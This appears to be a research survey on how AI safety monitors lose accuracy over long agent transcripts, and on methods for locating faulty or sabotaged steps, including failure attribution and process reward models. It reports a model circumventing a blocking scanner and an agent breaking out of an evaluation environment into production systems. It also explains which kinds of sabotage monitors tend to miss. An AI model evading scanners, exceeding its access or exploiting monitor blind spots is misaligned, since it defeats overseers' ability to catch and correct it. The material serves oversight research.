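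In 2026, researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program measured the effect on monitors using GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at several levels of reasoning effort. Their prompt resembled the one Anthropic uses to monitor transcripts after the fact. It describes the harmful behaviour to look for, including sabotage and deception, and requires the answer to begin with "true" or "false". They adjusted it slightly for each model to keep the false positive rate on clean transcripts below 2%.

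One test took clean transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and added an obviously malicious command to one of the agent's actions. The other took transcripts in which an agent does something subtler, maliciously disabling a firewall, and added ordinary coding work either before them or both before and after. In both tests, the researchers knew where the harmful act was and could vary the amount of other material without changing the act.

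After 800,000 tokens of ordinary activity, the models missed the firewall act 2 to 30 times more often than in the original transcripts. These ratios do not show which model is best. A model whose miss rate rose thirtyfold must have originally missed at most about 3% of the acts, and a model whose miss rate only doubled could still miss more of them in total. The researchers also did not measure false positive rates precisely, so comparing one model across transcript lengths is more reliable than comparing different models.

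Monitors also missed more of the obvious commands as transcripts got longer, and no model caught all of them in the longest transcripts. In both tests, monitors were worst at catching acts in the middle of a transcript. The effect was strongest in a model without extended reasoning, which caught the firewall act as little as 5% of the time when ordinary work came before and after it. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning also got worse, but by much less.

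The researchers tried four remedies:

- More reasoning usually increased the share of acts caught. But GPT-5.4 did not benefit on the firewall transcripts that began with ordinary work, and Claude Opus 4.6 did not use the larger reasoning budget it was given.
- Repeated checks during the run also helped, because the monitor sometimes saw the act while it was still recent. Each check included everything up to that point, which makes frequent checking expensive. Fifty evenly spaced checks process as much text as 25.5 readings of the full transcript, before any savings from reusing earlier computation.
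- Reminders after every tool call to look for malicious actions helped with the obvious commands, but not with the firewall act when it had 300,000 tokens of ordinary work on each side.
- Fine-tuning, or further training, was the least convincing. The researchers trained the older GPT-4.1 on inputs of up to 65,000 tokens. Training on transcripts with one malicious line added produced large gains on very similar tests but no statistically significant gain on the firewall transcripts. Training on invented company logs with rules to enforce helped slightly with the obvious commands and made the model worse on the firewall act.

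The success of repeated checks suggests that the models often could recognize the harmful act but failed to pick it out of a long input. This is more encouraging than a failure to understand the act, because developers can change how much a monitor reads at once. All the tested models also have successors, which may handle long inputs better. However, every harmful act in the study occupied a short stretch of the transcript. Sabotage spread across several distant edits could be harder to recognize, and having just read one of those edits might not help the monitor.

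### The price of splitting a transcript

An obvious response is to divide a long transcript into windows and judge each one separately. Every window is short enough to read well, and a flag immediately narrows the search to a small part of the run. But every window is also another opportunity for a false alarm. If a monitor wrongly flags a clean window with probability *f*, and its errors in *n* windows are independent, then

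share of clean transcripts flagged = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a monitor has a 2% false positive rate per window and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in a 50-window transcript is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. To keep that chance at 2%, the rate per window would have to be 1 − 0.98^(1/50), or about 0.04%.

| Windows | Clean transcripts flagged at 2% per window | Rate per window needed for a total of 2% |
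|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 10% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 18% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 64% | 0.04% |
| 100 | 87% | 0.02% |

Independence is a strong assumption. If the agent is doing legitimate security work, for example, many windows from the same run may look suspicious, while most other runs trigger no alarms. False alarms would then be concentrated in fewer transcripts, and fewer than 64% of harmless transcripts would be flagged. If the monitor's mistakes always fell in the same 2% of transcripts, splitting would not increase the total at all. The real figure depends on the monitor and the work it reads, so developers have to measure it on whole transcripts. Pramod and colleagues count a harmless transcript as a false positive if any part of it is flagged, and they allow this in up to 10% of harmless transcripts.

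Raising the threshold for a flag reduces false alarms but also misses more real cases. If suspicion scores for clean and harmful windows follow two bell curves of equal width, a monitor that catches 90% of harmful windows at a false positive rate of 2% catches only about 49% at a rate of 0.04%. On these assumptions, splitting the transcript into windows is worthwhile only if reading the whole transcript at once would catch less than half of the harmful acts. Only some of the monitors in the long-transcript tests were that bad.

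*Back to Basics* (2026) tests whether hints from formal program analysis help weaker models monitor stronger ones. The hints improved detection, but at very low false positive rates the weaker monitors were still not effective enough against the cleverest attacks. The paper recommends using these monitors as an early layer, followed by other checks.

At a false positive rate of 2% per window, the first monitor raises one false alarm on average in a clean transcript of 50 windows, so a second monitor that checks only flagged windows would read about one window per clean transcript. If the second monitor also has a 2% false positive rate, and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, the combined rate is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% per window, which is the rate needed. If each monitor independently catches 90% of harmful windows, both will flag 81% of them, compared with 49% for a single stricter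 monitor. In practice, two similar models will often be misled by the same window, so the second check will remove fewer false alarms than it would if their mistakes were independent.

Even if a monitor raised no false alarms, a developer would need to test it on about 7,500 independent clean windows to conclude with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is below 0.04%. HINTBench has only 136 safe transcripts in its main set, far too few for such a test.

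Splitting the transcript into windows also makes the verdict on the whole run less informative. Suppose a sabotaged transcript has 50 windows and the monitor misses the one containing the sabotage. With a 2% false positive rate per window, it still has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of the other 49. A test that counts any flag on a sabotaged transcript as a success would count this as a detection, even though the flag would send a reviewer to an innocent part of the run.

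Some harm is visible only across several windows. If the invented transcript were split into windows of 25 steps, the instruction, the filter edit and the jump in the score would each fall in a different window. A developer could copy the instruction into every window, which would help the monitor flag step 61 as suspicious. But to see the edit together with its effect on the score, the monitor would also need a summary of the other windows or much longer windows.

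### What laboratories' monitors read

OpenAI moved towards judging whole transcripts in 2026 because its checks on single actions were missing too much. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a long-running model after it behaved in ways that earlier evaluations had not covered. In one incident, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem, and when a scanner blocked it, it found a way around the scanner. Each step could look acceptable on its own, but nobody would have approved the outcome. A monitor that read the full transcript would have had strong evidence, because the model wrote in its reasoning that it was circumventing the scanner.

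The new monitor follows the whole run as it happens. It can pause the run and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI tested it by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. The test is useful evidence that the monitor addresses known problems, but weaker evidence about unfamiliar ones, particularly because OpenAI designed the safeguards in response to incidents like these.

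More than one monitor can judge a whole transcript. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI was using GPT-5.4 Thinking to monitor 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with access to everything the agent saw, wrote and did. An OpenAI researcher said that the company also ran several different monitors over each run, including older models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the four automated layers its system had by October. These are, in order: probes of the model's internal activations, a model that reviews the agent's work, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation. People then respond.

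## Searching a long transcript for the faulty step

After a monitor flags a run, someone has to find the faulty step. Language models can do much of this search, and their accuracy depends partly on how much of the log they read at a time and in what order. All the tests described here involve unintentional errors, and most use runs the researchers already knew had failed.

### The basic procedures

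In 2025, Zhang, Yin and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare four ways of searching the logs in Who&When:

- Reading everything at once: the model reads the task and the complete log, then names the responsible agent and step.
- Scanning: the model goes through the log one step at a time and stops at the first step it judges to be a mistake.
- Halving, or binary search: the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then does the same with that half until one step is left.
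- The hybrid: the model reads everything to name the responsible agent, then scans only that agent's steps.

These are the results on the 58 longer logs, where a random guess finds the right step 4.2% of the time:

| Procedure | Token cost | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | 17,106 | 57.0% | 4.4% |
| Halving | 34,659 | 44.0% | 6.9% |
| Scan | 87,720 | 36.0% | 7.9% |
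| Hybrid | 149,177 | 57.0% | 12.3% |

The hybrid found the right step most often, but in only 12.3% of the logs, or about 7 of 58. It used almost nine times as many tokens as reading everything at once, and more than the total for the two procedures it combines. One likely reason is that its scan ignores mistakes by other agents, so it reads further into the log before stopping.

On the short logs, the scan (15.3%), halving (16.6%) and reading everything at once all did worse than chance (19.1%). When GPT-4o also received the correct answer to the task, the scan rose to 25.5% and halving to 24.0%, but reading everything at once stayed below chance. Without the answer, reading everything at once also fell below chance on the longer logs. A team looking for sabotage will often have no correct answer to give the model, so the figures without it are probably more relevant.

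Naagarajan and Streif (2026) point out in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* that random guessing is also too easy a comparison. A rule that always picks the last step, without reading the log, is right in 12% of the longer Who&When logs, about as often as the hybrid. In one of their own sets of customer-service runs, the same rule was right 96% of the time, because most of the agents gave up and the step where they gave up was labeled as the fault. When Naagarajan and Streif scored only failures whose decisive step they could confirm by replaying the run, the rule did little better than chance.

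The scan is also more likely to raise a false alarm before it reaches the faulty step when that step comes late in a long log. To reach the edit at step 61 of the invented case, the model has to pass 60 earlier steps without flagging any of them. If it wrongly flags 2% of sound steps and its errors are independent, it has only a 30% chance of getting that far (0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.30). The scan's accuracy did fall especially steeply as the Who&When logs got longer, and all three basic procedures scored close to zero on logs of 93 to 130 steps. But the scan can run while the agent is still working, since it never looks ahead. It can also reach the end without naming a step, whereas the other procedures always name one.

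### Why halving needs a very reliable judge

Repeatedly halving a log of 156 steps narrows it to one step in at most eight decisions (2⁷ = 128 and 2⁸ = 256), but a wrong decision permanently discards the half that contains the fault. If the model is right with probability *p* at each decision and its errors are independent, the chance that all *n* decisions are right is *p*ⁿ.

| Accuracy at each decision | All eight decisions right |
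|---|---|
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 95% | 66% |
| 99% | 92% |

Programmers can find which saved version of their code introduced a bug by repeatedly halving the range of versions, because they can run a test on each version they check. A transcript usually has no such test, so the search relies on a model's judgement of which half looks worse.

This judgement can easily go wrong at the first cut. In the invented case, the cut separates steps 1 to 78 from steps 79 to 156. The edit is in the first half, but the jump in the score and the merge are in the second, so a model that chooses the half with more suspicious evidence will discard the edit. If the answers were independent, asking three times and taking the majority would raise accuracy at each decision from 90% to 97%, and the chance of getting all eight decisions right to 80%. But the jump in the score would probably mislead the model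 in the same way each time.

On LongRCA's 1,140 failed runs, halving with DeepSeek-V4-Flash found the exact step in 3.4% of cases, compared with 5.3% for the scan and 7.6% for reading everything at once. On a fixed subset of 200 runs, switching from DeepSeek-V4-Flash to the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol raised halving's success rate from 7.5% to 15.5%, which is close to what the table gives for 80% accuracy at each decision. Even then, halving did slightly worse than reading everything at once, which scored 17.0%.

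### Stronger models and better-organized searches

The 2025 results on Who&When are out of date. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave stronger models the short logs and tools for reading them. GPT-5.5 identified the faulty step on its first attempt in 51.6% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 37.3%.

A better procedure can do as much as a better model. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, reached 50.0% on the same short logs with the old GPT-4o, and 32.8% on the longer ones. Their method, EMFA, works backwards from the visible failure:

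1. The model works out from the task what a successful result requires, then finds the step where the failure shows, usually the final answer.
2. It maps which steps used information from which earlier steps.
3. It follows these links back from the failure, then goes forward again and notes where an error enters, spreads or gets repaired. It also looks for loops in which agents keep trying without making progress.
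4. It picks at most two suspects from the chains of errors and two from the loops.
5. It judges for each suspect whether correcting that step would have rescued the run.

The last stage relies on the model's judgement, because EMFA does not rerun anything. But when Liao and colleagues skipped the tracing and asked GPT-4o to pick the suspects directly, accuracy on the longer logs fell from 32.8% to 19.0%.

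*ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a network for the task. The network converts each step into a list of numbers, combines it with information about the steps before and after it and about the agent that acted, and outputs a probability that the step is faulty. It found the right step in 63.3% of its test runs, compared with 18% to 22% for the three basic procedures. The comparison favours ASCon because its training and test runs are probably similar. It might do much worse on sabotage, for which there are few training examples.

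A newer model is not always better at finding the faulty step. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), which tests a system that considers several possible failures before choosing one, found that using GPT-5.1 did not consistently improve accuracy. Some of the paper's runs also had several plausible failure points, so a stronger model could find a real error and still get no credit.

### Going back for evidence the model has not read

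Long logs create a different problem, because a model with tools may settle on a plausible cause after reading only part of the record. This can matter in real investigations, such as the one that followed a 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face. An agent running on OpenAI models had exploited flaws in OpenAI's evaluation environment and gotten into Hugging Face's production systems. Investigators went through more than 70,000 messages and files to reconstruct the attack, and according to Raj and colleagues, each pass turned up evidence that earlier ones had missed.

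Raj and colleagues tried to make models search in this way. After the model's first answer, they gave it three more turns, each time instructing it to challenge its conclusion and look for evidence it had not examined. In a control condition, they used the extra turns only to ask the model to reconsider.

| Test and model | First answer | After reconsidering | After searching again |
|---|---|---|---|
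| TRAIL, GPT-5.5 | 14.3% | 17.0% | 20.7% |
| TRAIL, Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.3% | 13.5% | 15.2% |
| Short Who&When logs, GPT-5.5 | 51.6% | 49.2% | 43.7% |
| Short Who&When logs, Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.3% | 34.9% | 34.9% |

In the TRAIL figures, an answer counts as correct only if it gives both the right location and the right type of error. TRAIL's logs have a median length of about 100,000 tokens, so the model often had more to read after its first answer. The short Who&When logs have a median of 2,400 tokens, and the model had usually read all of a log before first answering, so the extra turns mainly pressured it to change its answer.

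The same method helped on a new set of 50 failed runs with a median length of 286,000 tokens, raising Claude Opus 4.8's F1 score from 0.471 to 0.608. However, this score measures whether the model identified the right kind of failure, not whether it found the right step. On the largest third of those logs, searching again brought no improvement.

Independent attempts worked less well than continuing one search. On TRAIL, combining four separate answers from Claude Opus 4.8 by majority vote cost $6.52 per run and scored worse at naming types of error than a single answer, which cost $1.59. Four turns of continued search cost $3.43 and scored better than either. Continuing a search therefore seems sensible only while much of the log remains unread.

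### RCTA: from summaries back to the original record

Zhang, Feng and colleagues developed Root-Cause Trajectory Attribution (RCTA) for the long runs in LongRCA. The method uses an ordinary language model without further training.

First, a program cuts the log into segments of at most 80 new steps and usually no more than 32,000 characters. A model summarizes each segment and lists steps that may be relevant to the failure. It then combines the summaries into an outline of the whole run. The average LongRCA run has about 182,000 characters, so it usually requires at least six segments and eight model calls in total.

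RCTA then retrieves the original text of up to 80 of the listed steps so the model can check what the agents wrote, since a summary might leave out the detail that matters.

The next stage compares each suspect step with the instruction that led to it. If one agent passed work to another, RCTA adds the nearest earlier instruction to the evidence, so the model can judge whether the second agent made the error or correctly followed a bad instruction. In one coding run of 162 steps, the instruction at step 27 asked for a new parser but did not mention connecting it to the function that needed its output. RCTA identified step 27 as the faulty step with each of four models, while none of the five other methods identified it with any of those models.

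Finally, a program checks that the agent and step named in the answer exist in the log and that any instruction the model cites matches the record. If a check fails, the model gets one more try. These checks prevent some invented references, but they cannot establish that the step caused the failure.

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, RCTA found the exact step in 24.1% of the 1,140 runs. The best earlier method, ECHO, which combines several levels of context with a vote, found it in 13.2%. RCTA's advantage was largest on long runs:

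| Steps in the run | Everything at once | ECHO | RCTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–63 | 21.4% | 27.9% | 34.8% |
| 64–129 | 6.2% | 11.4% | 18.5% |
| 130–172 | 2.8% | 7.1% | 21.2% |
| 173–220 | 0.9% | 7.9% | 18.6% |
| 221–728 | 1.9% | 6.1% | 23.6% |

The groups contain different mixes of tasks, so length may not explain all of the differences. Zhang, Feng and colleagues also did not give the methods equal token budgets, so RCTA's advantage could come partly from using more computation.

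RCTA came within five steps of the one labelled as faulty in 37.4% of runs, and it named the responsible agent in 51.1%. Always naming the agent most often at fault in each source of runs would identify the right agent in 40.3%, only 10.8 percentage points lower.

Stronger models improved RCTA only a little. On the 200-run subset, it scored 27.0% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 30.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5% with Kimi K3. In 56 of those runs, none of the six methods found the labelled step with any of the four models compared in detail. Some of those labels may be debatable, given how often the annotators disagreed.

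The answers also vary from one attempt to the next. When Zhang, Feng and colleagues repeated RCTA three times on 30 runs, any two attempts named the same step only 50% to 57% of the time. An investigator should therefore treat a single answer as a place to start reading.

It is less clear which parts of RCTA make it work. Removing any one of four components lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 6 percentage points, but none of these drops was statistically significant. The comparison with earlier instructions seems to help mainly when an instruction is the root cause. In 41 such runs, accuracy fell by 27 points without the instructions, while in 39 runs with other root causes it did not change. The comparison would add little in the invented case, where a single agent does all the work.

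### Following unsupported claims to the answer

The methods described so far mostly return one step. TELBench, the benchmark in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, requires methods to find every harmful span in a run. It has 1,000 runs by research agents, with an average of 12 spans each. A span is a series of actions with one local aim, such as checking a source.

The paper's own method, DRIFT, tracks the agent's claims. It begins by listing the claims that matter to the answer. For each one, it records where the agent introduced it, where the agent first relied on it, and which later spans reused it. This separates possibilities the agent was exploring from claims it had started to treat as fact.

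DRIFT then looks for evidence in the transcript and rates the support for each claim as direct, weak, missing or conflicting. Poor support alone doesn't make a claim an error, since the agent may have dropped it. In the last stage, DRIFT traces which of the poorly supported claims affected the answer and marks the spans where the agent committed to them, reused them or put them in its conclusion.

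Suppose the agent in the invented case writes at step 61 that the filter "now skips crashed cases". DRIFT could record this as a claim, find that nobody checked which cases the filter skips, and mark both the edit and the later steps that rely on the score. The reviewer could then trace the edit's consequences, which is more useful for repair than a single step number. But if the agent changes the filter without making any claim about it, DRIFT may have nothing to trace.

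DRIFT improved results with every model in the main comparison:

| Model | F1 over spans, plain prompt | F1 over spans, DRIFT | First error right, plain prompt | First error right, DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.9 | 54.9 | 11.3% | 24.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.9 | 52.5 | 14.9% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.5 | 50.5 | 10.3% | 23.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.0 | 48.4 | 15.7% | 19.9% |

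Finding the first error was still much harder than finding some of the errors. On the 400 hardest runs, the best DRIFT result for locating the first error was only 12.0%, while a random guess among 12 spans would be right about 8% of the time. General coding agents were not a reliable substitute. Running DeepSeek-V3.2 inside OpenAI's coding agent Codex lowered its F1 from 22.5 to 12.1, though GPT-5.4 improved slightly in Codex.

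### Judging each span separately

In the Deepchecks method that Madvil and colleagues describe, a model assesses each model call and tool call separately. It scores each call from 1 to 5 on criteria such as whether the output follows the instructions, whether the reasoning is sound and whether the tool did its job, and it explains each score. The assessing model may also see neighbouring calls. A score below a set threshold counts as a failure.

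Other checks cover the agent's work as a whole, including whether it followed its plan and whether it kept repeating the same tool call. These are needed because some faults only appear across several calls. In one TRAIL run, an agent had to find airflow figures in a YouTube video and invented them instead. The separate assessments caught a badly formed tool call but missed the agent's poor search strategy, which the overall checks caught. Both caught the invented figures.

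The written explanations can be misleading, however. One of the agent's calls in that run got only 2 out of 5 for reasoning, but according to the explanation, the agent had "responsibly provided approximate values". A reviewer who relied on the explanation could easily dismiss the flag. Sabotage accompanied by a plausible reason might get a similarly favourable explanation and a higher score.

When Deepchecks used GPT-5.4 as the judge, 82.3% of the locations it marked in TRAIL's research runs and 86.0% of those in the coding runs matched a labelled error. When GPT-5.4 read each whole run at once, the figures were 29.2% and 7.0%, and the model could not process 6% of the research runs and 23% of the coding runs because they were too long. Assessing parts of a run separately avoids this limit. These scores measure only precision, not how many errors either approach missed.

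A typical TRAIL run also contains several errors, which makes high precision easier to achieve. In the invented case, a method that wrongly marked 2% of the sound steps would raise about three false alarms, so even if it also marked step 61, only about one in four of its marks would be right.

Deepchecks can combine these marks into a verdict on the whole run, but by default it fails the run if a single call fails. Madvil and colleagues acknowledge that this gives too much weight to small errors, such as a formatting slip that doesn't affect the result. A long run would probably fail for some trivial reason, so the verdict would give an overseer little evidence about sabotage.

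### When the run appears to have succeeded

Most of these methods begin with the knowledge that something went wrong, which the team in the invented case does not have. Each method would run into a different difficulty there:

| Method | What it assumes about the fault | Difficulty in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at once, halving | The log contains a mistake | It names a step even if the run is clean |
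| Scan | The mistake is recognizable without later steps | The edit looks ordinary before the score jumps |
| Hybrid | One agent is mainly to blame | There is only one agent, so naming it narrows nothing |
| EMFA | The failure is visible at or near the end | The final result looks good |
| RCTA | The task failed, and the summaries pick out relevant steps | A summary may repeat the agent's innocent reason for the edit |
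| DRIFT | The agent relied on a poorly supported claim | The agent may never make a claim about the filter |
| Deepchecks | The fault shows in one call or in the agent's overall behaviour | The edit may look sound, and the task looks complete |

*ReCast* (2026), which trains a model to rank the steps of a run, defines a successful run as having no root cause. It puts all the steps of such a run in the non-root class, though it notes that a non-root step may still contain an error. If a sabotaged run passes as a success, the harmful edit gets the same label as the harmless steps around it, and a model trained on such labels could learn to ignore it.

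Some methods don't need a known failure. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes OAT, a system that learns what successful runs look like and flags departures from that pattern. This could help if sabotage involves unusual behaviour. But the edit at step 61 looks like routine coding, and the training data could contain sabotage that nobody noticed.

DRIFT and Deepchecks do not need a failed run either, but their tests provide little evidence about false alarms on clean work. All 1,000 runs in TELBench, for example, contain at least one error. The false alarm rate could be high, since the GPT-6 models in Shen and colleagues' study often named mistakes in successful runs.

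A failed run is also hard to recognize when the agent reports no problem. Naagarajan and Streif studied "silent" failures, in which an agent leaves a customer-service task unfinished but raises no error and answers fluently. They had Mistral-24B, a fairly small model, judge whether each run had failed. It labeled 99% of them as failures, and its confidence did not separate failed runs from successful ones. Whether a run succeeded depended on the final state of a database, and a successful run could end with the same polite message as a failed one.

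Their better detector used the agent's internal activations, the numbers its model computes as it runs. At a false positive rate of 10%, 25% of the runs it flagged would be real failures if one run in 20 had failed, but only 6% would be if one in 100 had. In the second case, about 94 of every 100 searches of flagged runs would look for a failure that never happened, and most of the procedures would still name a step.

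Evidence from outside the transcript would make the search much easier. If the team ran the old and new pipelines on the same model and got different scores, it would know that the new one was wrong and could give the searcher a specific symptom. EMFA could then trace back from the score, and RCTA's summaries could flag anything that affects which cases the pipeline counts. The model would still have to find the edit, but it would not have to guess whether one existed.

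## Scoring every step, sentence or token

A model prompted to search a log usually returns one step and a reason for choosing it. Researchers have also built models that score every step, so a reviewer can see where a long piece of work begins to look unsound. Most of this research is on solutions to math problems, where a step is a sentence or a short paragraph. Researchers call these models process reward models because developers often use the scores as rewards when training other models.

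### How a process reward model works

A process reward model scores a solution after every step. It takes the problem and the steps so far, and outputs the probability that those steps are sound. An outcome reward model scores only the finished answer.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses a common design. A language model reads the solution, with a blank line after each step. At every token the model computes internal activations, which are a long list of numbers, and a small classifier turns the list at each blank line into a probability of error. The model reads from left to right, so the probability after step 4 depends only on the problem and the first four steps. One reading gives a score for every step. Other scorers write out their reasoning. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to analyse each step in words before labelling it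 correct or incorrect.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) made the approach well known. Its dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 steps from 75,000 solutions, according to *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye et al., 2026). People judged the steps but stopped at the first error in each solution, so the data contains little about what happens after a mistake.

Human labels are expensive, so many later projects instead score a step by having a model finish the solution from there many times and counting how often the final answer is right. This estimates the chance of eventual success rather than whether the step itself is sound. A wrong step can score well if the model usually recovers from it, and a correct step can score badly if the rest of the problem is hard. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, point out that researchers use the term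 "process reward model" for both kinds of score. Someone looking for sabotage needs scores for soundness, since a saboteur's chance of delivering good work may be low from the start.

Jia and colleagues need even less labelling. They train their model only on whether each final answer was right, using the principle that a solution is faulty if any part of it is. In theory, a developer who knew which transcripts contained sabotage, but not where, could train a scorer the same way. However, a final answer in mathematics is easy to check, and there is no such check for whether an agent's run was honest.

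### From scores to a location

Step scores need a definition of correctness that still makes sense after a mistake. If step 4 contains a false equation and step 5 draws a valid conclusion from it, is step 5 correct? Jia and colleagues avoid the question by judging the solution so far, not the single step. Let *y*ₜ be 1 if the first *t* steps contain an error and 0 if they don't. Then

*y*ₜ₊₁ ≥ *y*ₜ

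because every longer version of a faulty solution still contains the fault. A six-step solution that goes wrong at step 4 has the labels 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, and the first 1 is the location of the error.

A scorer outputs probabilities, so a developer also has to choose a threshold. The first step that scores below the threshold counts as the error. Suppose the scores are 0.97, 0.94, 0.91, 0.42, 0.61 and 0.38, and the threshold is 0.5. The error is then step 4. Step 6 has the lowest score, but the solution has already gone wrong by then. A threshold of 0.4 would mark step 6 instead, and one of 0.95 would mark step 2.

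The rise from 0.42 to 0.61 also conflicts with the definition, because a solution cannot become more likely to be error-free as it gets longer. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) attributes such conflicts to standard training, which treats each score as a separate prediction.

Gadetsky and colleagues use the scores differently. They treat each score *s*ₜ as the probability that step *t* is sound if all the earlier steps are. The probability that the first error is at step *j* is then

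P(first error at *j*) = *s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ⱼ₋₁ × (1 − *s*ⱼ)

For the six scores above, this gives:

| First error | Probability |
|---|---|
| Step 1 | 3% |
| Step 2 | 6% |
| Step 3 | 8% |
| Step 4 | 48% |
| Step 5 | 14% |
| Step 6 | 13% |
| No error | 8% |

Step 4 is still the best guess for the first error, but the chance that the error is elsewhere or that there is none is slightly over 50%. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong at step 4 can use the table to decide where to look next.

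Gan and colleagues drop the assumption that an error lasts for ever. Their model estimates two probabilities at each step: that the step breaks a valid solution (*b*ₜ) and that it repairs a broken one (*r*ₜ). The score is then

*s*ₜ = *s*ₜ₋₁ × (1 − *b*ₜ) + (1 − *s*ₜ₋₁) × *r*ₜ

If the score is 0.91 and the next step has a break probability of 0.55 and a repair probability of 0.05, the score falls to 0.41. A later step with a high repair probability can raise it again. Allowing for repair suits agents, which often fix their own mistakes, and fits the definition of the root cause as an error that nobody repairs. The repair term helped only a little in mathematics, where removing it lowered the model's score on the benchmark described below from 65.8 to 64.5.

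Step scores may be more useful for finding the first error than for measuring quality. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Save the Good Prefix* that the raw scores are noisy and often biased, and that the location of the first error has a clear right answer, while the score for a step does not. When training models, they therefore use the scorer only to find the first error, then reward the steps before it and penalize the rest. In a sample of 3,000 wrong solutions, 88% began with at least one correct step, and the correct opening made up 34% of the solution on average.

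### Results on ProcessBench and a harder test

ProcessBench is the standard test of whether a scorer can find the first error. It has about 3,400 solutions written by language models, for problems that range from school arithmetic to mathematical olympiads. Experts marked the earliest wrong step in each solution or recorded that there was none. Let *a* be the share of faulty solutions in which the scorer names exactly the right step, and *b* the share of sound solutions in which it finds no error. The score is their harmonic mean:

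score = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

Researchers also call this score F1, but it is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on sound solutions and the accuracy on faulty ones, whereas the F1 scores for agent logs combine precision and recall. The harmonic mean prevents a scorer from doing well by approving everything. On the olympiad problems, for example, Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct recognized 97.3% of the sound solutions but found the error in only 19.5% of the faulty ones. Its F1 is 32.5, while an ordinary average would be 58.4.

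The following average scores over the four sets of problems come from Zhang, Jiao and colleagues; Jia and colleagues; and Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*.

| Scorer | Source of its judgement | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | General reasoning model, given a prompt | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Training on step labels | 78.3 |
| GPRM-14B | Training on step analyses by a stronger model, then on hard cases | 75.8 |
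| GPT-4o | General model, given a prompt | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Training on human step labels | 56.5 |
| Jia and colleagues' 7B model | Training on final answers only | 40.2 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | Training on the chance of eventual success | 31.5 |

The best result is from o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024, and the comparison leaves out the leading models of 2026. Specialized scorers are smaller and cheaper to run, which matters to a developer who wants to score every step of every solution. But nothing in the table suggests that they find errors more accurately than a strong general model. The models also differ in size and starting point, so the table is only a rough guide to which kind of training works best.

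High scores on ProcessBench don't carry over to harder material. Pandit and colleagues collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad-level problems, most of which require a proof. Experts spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 37.3 on this set, down from 78.3 on ProcessBench. The weaker scorers failed mainly by approving nearly every step. This is worrying for oversight because the scorer was weaker than the models whose work it was checking, as a cheap monitor often would be.

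GPT-5 did best on the same solutions, scoring 89.5 for judging whole solutions, 85.8 for labelling single steps and 69.7 for finding the first error. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 73.4 for judging whole solutions but 39.3 for finding the first error. As with agent transcripts, how well a model judges the whole is a poor guide to whether it can find the error.

### Why the first error is harder to find than most errors

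Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, measured the same gap on logic problems with planted errors. They took a chain of deductions that a symbolic prover had verified, corrupted one step in the middle, and recomputed all the later steps from the corrupted result, so the rest of the chain was consistent with the error. For most types of error, the prover also confirmed that the corrupted step did not follow from the steps before it. The location of the first error was therefore certain, unlike in most human labelling.

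Five models each judged 100 chains of 7 to 10 steps. The last column below is a simple prediction that assumes a model's mistakes are independent. If the first error is at step 5, a model must approve the first four steps and reject the fifth, so its predicted success rate is its single-step accuracy to the fifth power.

| Model | Steps classified correctly | First error found | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
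| Gemini 3.1 | 94.1% | 82.5% | 74% |
| GPT-5 | 86.6% | 57.5% | 49% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 63.2% | 10.3% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.8% | 33.3% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 47.9% | 16.0% | 3% |

Chi and Wang's figures don't establish their conclusion that finding the first error is more than ordinary step classification, though it may be true. All five models found the first error at least as often as predicted if their mistakes were independent, so the need to get several decisions right in a row could explain the whole gap.

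This is a serious problem on long transcripts, as it is for a prompted scan of a log. A scorer that is right on 94.1% of steps would have only a 2% chance of finding the edit at step 61 of the invented run. For a 90% chance, it would need to be right on about 99.8% of steps.

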